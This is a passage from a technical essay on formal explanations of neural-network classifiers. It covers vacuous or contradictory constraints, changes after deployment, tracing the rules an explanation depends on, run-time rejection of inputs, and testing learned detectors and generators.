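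Verification researchers call a property vacuous if it passes only because its condition is never met. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described the problem in 2001, along with an efficient way to detect it, and commercial verification tools now check for it routinely. For constrained explanations, the check is trivial because it only requires evaluating the constraint on the explained input. If that input is permitted, it is a permitted completion of every set the loop tests, so none of the proofs can be vacuous. It may still be the only permitted completion, as with the explanation {c} in the majority vote.

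At the other extreme, the constraints can be so tight that the empty set is sufficient. The two-feature network with x₂ ≤ x₁ scores every permitted input at x₁ − 0.2 and outputs class 1 if the score is positive. Suppose x₁ happens to be at least 0.3 throughout the data, and a program adds this as a rule. Every permitted input then scores at least 0.1 and gets class 1, so the explanation is empty. There is no contrastive explanation either, because no permitted input has another class. The result is correct, but it shows only that the constraints alone determine the output. An input with x₁ = 0.1 would get the other class, but the added rule excludes it, so no explanation would reveal this.

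If constraints contradict each other, no input satisfies them, so the empty set is sufficient for every class. Cooper and Amgoud therefore require that at least one input satisfy all the constraints together. Rules without exceptions in the training data always meet this requirement, because every training row satisfies them, but a long list of hand-written rules may not meet it.

### Changes after deployment

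*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that formal verification relies on assumptions fixed at design time, while the system operates in an environment nobody can fully anticipate. In the hiring example, {college} explained a rejection because every graduate of the women's college was a woman. If the college starts admitting men, the classifier will accept its male graduates and the explanation will become false. The classifier hasn't changed and the old proof is still valid, so nothing alerts the employer. The explanation {sex} would still be true after this change. Even a proof over the full feature space fails if the form gains an answer outside the declared domain.

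The meaning of a constraint can also change without anyone editing it. Networks usually receive normalised numbers, calculated by subtracting the average from the value and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average weight is 75 kg and the standard deviation is 15 kg, the rule "at most 150 kg" becomes "at most 5". Suppose developers retrain the network on new patients, with an average of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 14 kg, but keep the limit of 5. The rule now means "at most 140 kg", and the proof no longer covers patients between 140 and 150 kg.

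*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between meaningful quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap. The specification language Vehicle addresses this gap by letting people write conditions in the original units and translating them automatically. *Vancomycert* (2026) uses Vehicle for a system that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its specification reads the averages and standard deviations from external files, which helps keep the specification consistent with the numbers used in training.

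Formal explanations, with or without constraints, also assume that the deployed network behaves like the one the solver analysed. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons why it may not. One is that many verifiers calculate with real numbers while computers round, and other researchers have used this difference to construct counterexamples to safety proofs. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't settle the matter because, as Roy and colleagues note, its queries refer to a network in a separate file, and that file's format, ONNX, still has no formal semantics.

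### What the constraint hides

Under requirement D2, constrained explanations can't reveal anything about the classifier's outputs for excluded inputs. Suppose a loan classifier approves every application that describes a pregnant man, because of a flaw in its training or because somebody planted the behaviour. If the constraint excludes pregnant men, no explanation will show this behaviour, but anyone who submits such an application will still get the loan. An unconstrained explanation of a refusal would have to include sex or pregnancy to rule out that combination.

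Unrealistic inputs are also a problem for heuristic methods. Yu and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that such inputs can be used to mislead sampling-based explainers.

### Rules that are true by definition

The safest constraints follow from the definitions of the features. For example, a month cannot be both January and February, and an income above $30,000 must also be above $20,000. No new data can disprove these constraints, so they cannot exclude a real person whose data are correctly encoded.

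Some software encodes a missing or unfamiliar category as a zero in every column, which breaks the rule that exactly one column contains a one. If such records reach the classifier, the constraint excludes real people. Requiring at most one column to contain a one would permit these records, but might make explanations longer.

It can also be hard to tell which rules are definitions. Gorji and Rubin list "pregnant implies woman" along with one-hot codes, but whether the rule is true depends on what the column records. If the column records the sex on a person's identity papers, a transgender man may be listed as male and pregnant.

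Rule A prescribes the flu medicine to everyone with the flu except pregnant women, so it would prescribe it to a pregnant man with the flu. Alice's constrained explanation, {pregnancy}, suggests that the system protects everyone who is pregnant, while her ordinary explanation, {sex, pregnancy}, doesn't. The constraint removes sex from the explanation, which would have alerted a doctor to the fault in rule A.

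### Tracing the rules behind an explanation

Nobody will review 2,000 rules for each decision, but an explanation may need only one or two of them. Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a set of rules sufficient for the proof. It takes a finished explanation and works like the deletion loop, with rules in place of features:

1. Check whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If so, report that it used none.
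2. Otherwise, start with all the rules and go through them one at a time.
3. Check whether the explanation is still sufficient without the current rule. If so, remove the rule permanently. If not, keep it.
4. Report the rules that remain.

As in the deletion loop, one pass is enough. With 2,000 rules, the algorithm makes at most 2,001 solver calls.

Take the separated man's explanation, {relationship, sex}, and four rules that Yu and colleagues extract from the six sample records.

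| Rule tested | Result without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands are married | still sufficient | remove |
| Wives are married | still sufficient | remove |
| Married men are husbands | fails for a married man outside a family | keep |
| Married women are wives | still sufficient | remove |

The explanation therefore depends only on the rule "married men are husbands". It would hold even if all the other rules were false, so the guarantee is stronger than the one the solver originally proved. A reader can now ask whether the census would count a married man who lives apart from his family as a husband.

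The reported set of rules is minimal, but other minimal sets may exist. Suppose the list also contains "men outside a family are separated". Either this rule or "married men are husbands" is enough for the proof, and the algorithm keeps whichever it tests last. A reader who sees only the rule about separated men may reject the explanation, even though a more plausible rule also supports it. Deleting the rejected rule from the constraint and checking the explanation again resolves this. If the explanation fails the check, the program has to add features to it.

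Tracing shows which rules matter but not whether they are true. In Yu and colleagues' tests, many of the rules in use could each be refuted by a single new record. For *compas* and *lending*, between 36 and 55 percent of them had size one. Such a rule has no "if" part and only states that a feature always, or never, has a certain value. It may be true by definition, or the value may be too rare to appear in the training data.

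Tracing achieves very little with a learned detector. The constraint is a single condition, "the detector accepts the input", so the algorithm can only report whether the proof used the detector. A list of the detector's weights wouldn't give the reader anything to judge.

### Showing both explanations

A program can also show the ordinary explanation next to the constrained one, so that a reader can see what the constraint changed. The ordinary explanation remains valid for people who break the constraint. Showing both works best with the two-pass deletion loop, which adds the constraint only in the second pass, so the features removed in that pass are exactly the ones whose omission depends on the constraint. For the separated man, that feature is his marital status. With the traced rule included, the result could read, "under 50k because he is a man outside a family and is separated; the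 last part is unnecessary if married men are always husbands".

If the program computes the two explanations independently, they may have no features in common, as in the majority vote, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Showing both also brings back the long lists that constraints were meant to shorten. This is acceptable for a table with ten columns, but for an image the ordinary explanation may contain hundreds of pixels.

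### Rejecting inputs at run time

If a program can check the constraint, it can reject any input that violates it without classifying it. The explanation is then true of every input the system classifies, whether or not the constraint describes the world correctly. If the constraint wrongly excludes some real people, they get no automatic decision, and a person has to handle their cases.

How much the guarantee weakens depends on how many inputs break the constraint. With the 2,000 rules above, that could be from 0.9 percent of inputs to all of them. Checking only the rules an explanation used reduces the number. With three such rules, at most 2.7 percent of all inputs break any of them. But if the explanation applies to only 2 percent of inputs, every one of those could still break a rule.

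*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a similar design. Before deployment, it divides the possible inputs into a region where a verifier has proved a controller safe and a region where it hasn't. While the robot runs, a small program checks which region the current input is in. It lets the controller act freely in the proved region and replaces any unsafe action elsewhere with a certified alternative. A robot may be able to stop, but a loan office has no equally neutral option, since refusing to decide also harms the applicant. These refusals would disproportionately affect people with unusual lives.

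Some constraints are hard to check at run time. An if-then rule takes a few comparisons and a detector has to run once, but a generator with a tolerance requires a search for a code whose image is close enough to the input. If the search fails, the input may be outside the permitted set, or the search may have missed a suitable code. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that not every verified property can be monitored directly during operation.

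Run-time checking is the best of these remedies for a learned detector because it makes the guarantee independent of the detector's accuracy. The system classifies only inputs that the detector accepts, and the proof covers all of those. But users can't tell whether the explanation covers another image without running the detector on it, so the explanation helps them predict what the classifier will do only if they have the detector.

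### Testing detectors and generators

Without a run-time check, the guarantee depends on how well the learned model describes real inputs. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may only approximate the intended set, in which case the solution is only partly guaranteed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise acknowledges that a proof using a generator is only as good as the network in its specification.

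There is no exact standard to compare such a model with. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only the inputs a network will meet in operation, but note that in most cases nobody can define this set mathematically. Researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the training inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) found that the regions a verifier could prove safe were too small to include the test images, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) makes the same criticism. Larger regions include too much. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher observe in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could produce.

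*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes describing inputs by which neurons they activate in the network. With these patterns, the researchers could verify a much larger region, which included 84 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits. If the patterns were used as a constraint, the other 16 percent would have no guarantee, even though they are ordinary digits.

People can also inspect a generator's output. *RBT4DNN* (2025) uses generators to create test images. The researchers had no precise specification to check the images against, so they inspected random samples independently and combined their judgements. This can reveal unrealistic images, which at worst lengthen an explanation. It is a poor way to find real images that the generator never produces, which can make an explanation false. Looking for those requires starting from real images and checking whether the generator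 can reproduce them.

Ghalan and colleagues add a stricter test, whether the network reacts to the described inputs as it does to real ones. They wanted to verify small networks that steer a simulated car through fog. A physics formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85 percent of the variation in the road area of the image. But the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a proof about the formula would have been misleading. Similar formulas for night failed the same way.

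They replaced the formula with pairs of simulator images from the same camera position, one clear and one foggy, and let the verifier search all the blends between them:

x(s) = clear + s · (foggy − clear), for s between 0 and 1.

One network passed at the conditions in the captured images, but its worst case lay at a blend of intermediate strength, which a constraint permitting only recorded inputs would have missed. However, only the two ends of each blend come from the simulator, and a half-and-half mixture may differ from real fog of half the density. The method also needs two images that are identical except for the weather, so the researchers rejected a dataset of real photographs because its paired images came from separate drives.

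An explainer could test the generator by comparing the classifier's outputs for real images with its outputs for the generator's versions of them. This would measure how good the generator is on average, but checking a particular explanation requires real images that match it. For a table of census records, 200 matching rows were enough to put an upper limit of 1.5 percent on the violation rate. An image explanation will probably match no held-out images, so nobody can estimate how many real images it misdescribes.
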